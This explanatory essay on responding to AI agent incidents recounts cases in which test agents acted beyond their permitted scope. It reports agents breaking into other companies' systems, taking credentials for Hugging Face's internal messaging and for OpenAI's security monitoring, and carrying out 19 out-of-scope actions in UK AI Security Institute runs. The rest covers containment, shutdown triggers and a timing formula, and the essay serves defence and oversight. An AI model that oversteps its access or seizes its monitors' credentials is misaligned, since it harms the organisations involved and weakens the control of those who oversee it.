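According to onyxdigital's *evaluations never sealed*, Anthropic found three incidents in its own tests on 24 July, told the affected organisations on 27 July and announced the incidents on 30 July. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything, so the warning was the first help they received. Raftari writes that Anthropic missed a fourth incident, from January, because its first search left out some sessions, and disclosed it only in September, so the wait for a diagnosis lasted months. Onyxdigital also reports that Meta confirmed on 5 August that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had entered and altered another company's systems.

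The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a related problem in late July. In 10 of 122 runs with seven models, it found a total of 19 actions outside the test's intended scope. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that 17 of them came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters, so this was not a sandbox escape. OpenAI points out that nobody had told the agents how they were allowed to use that access. The rate of about 8% of runs is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary deployments misbehave.

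According to onyxdigital, the institute stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour of its alert on 28 July. The law firm Pinsent Masons says the institute cut off all its users' access to the models later that day. This was much quicker than OpenAI's response, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* explains that the institute had not designed its monitoring to watch runs as they happened. Nobody therefore slowed or stopped the agents in the three days before the alert.

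### Restricting access while a patch goes in

Slowing a failure makes more sense when responders already have a fix and only need time to apply it. Suppose researchers find a critical flaw in software that runs many websites, and word of it leaks early. The developers publish a fix, but every site still has to install it, and attackers may exploit the flaw first.

A news site could limit access to its pages until its engineers install the fix. Readers would lose some service for a few hours, but attackers would have fewer ways to reach the flaw.

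The site's operators would know what was wrong and have a fix, so they could estimate how long the restrictions would last. They would also control the site they were restricting, and readers can easily bear missing a news page. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July without a full diagnosis or a complete fix.

### Keeping the response able to act

While they wait for relief, responders must keep control of their own systems. At Hugging Face, the agents obtained working credentials for the company's internal messaging system, which its responders might have used to plan their defence. On 19 July the agents also took credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring. A response team therefore needs reserves the failure cannot reach, such as a separate way to talk, administrator accounts that no agent can use, and staff who are not already exhausted. Hugging Face advises having a capable AI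 model tested and ready on one's own computers before an incident.

The team also needs an exit it has tested. Most of Clarke's men left St. Vith by a track that he had scouted only the day before, and they were lucky that it froze. When a delay is failing, an AI company's exit is usually a full shutdown. This can take longer than people expect, and a company can find out how long only by practising it. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July and blocked new ones by the next day. It had reported the whole family of internal models shut down by 23 July, but found and shut down one more version on 29 July. OpenAI is now building tools to halt every test of a given kind at once.

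Raftari recommends that tests resume only when there is evidence that the boundary holds. OpenAI's restart in July shows why this rule is needed, because the engineers had closed the holes they knew about but had not explained why agents kept finding new ones.

Finally, responders need to agree beforehand when they will stop trying to slow the failure and shut everything down instead. During an incident there is always a reason to wait another hour, because the fix seems close and a shutdown is obviously disruptive. OpenAI's new rule for its tests removes some of the temptation to wait. When a serious alert reaches the safety, security and research teams, they have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, and would probably have changed the decision on 27 June. OpenAI also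 says that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The company made that estimate with hindsight, and in June it let the test run despite an alarm.

For a service that people depend on, 30 minutes may be too strict, but the trigger still has to allow for the time that a shutdown takes. Suppose the companies with the faulty messaging agents can tolerate L affected deployments, the number doubles every d hours, and switching everything off takes s hours. They have to start when the number reaches:

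L / 2^(s/d)

If the limit is 1,000 deployments, the number affected doubles every three hours and a shutdown takes five and a half hours, responders must start the shutdown when the fault has reached about 280 deployments. If the slowing measure fails and the number doubles every hour again, they must start at about 22. The fault had already reached 40 when they noticed it, so in that case they should start the shutdown at once.

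A count is not enough for every failure, since one stolen administrator password can matter more than hundreds of duplicate payments. The invoice company might therefore set several triggers, and shut down if any one of them is met:

- The total loss, including what the company will lose while shutting down, approaches what it can bear.
- The engineers still have no diagnosis at an hour fixed in advance.
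- The agents begin causing harm that nobody can reverse.
- The failure reaches the accounts or tools that the responders need.

Someone must have the authority to act on these triggers at any time without first reaching an executive. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test automatically if the people it alerts do not answer. Automatically shutting down a hospital's ordering agent could be dangerous, so the better default there may be to pass the work to staff who have practised doing it manually.
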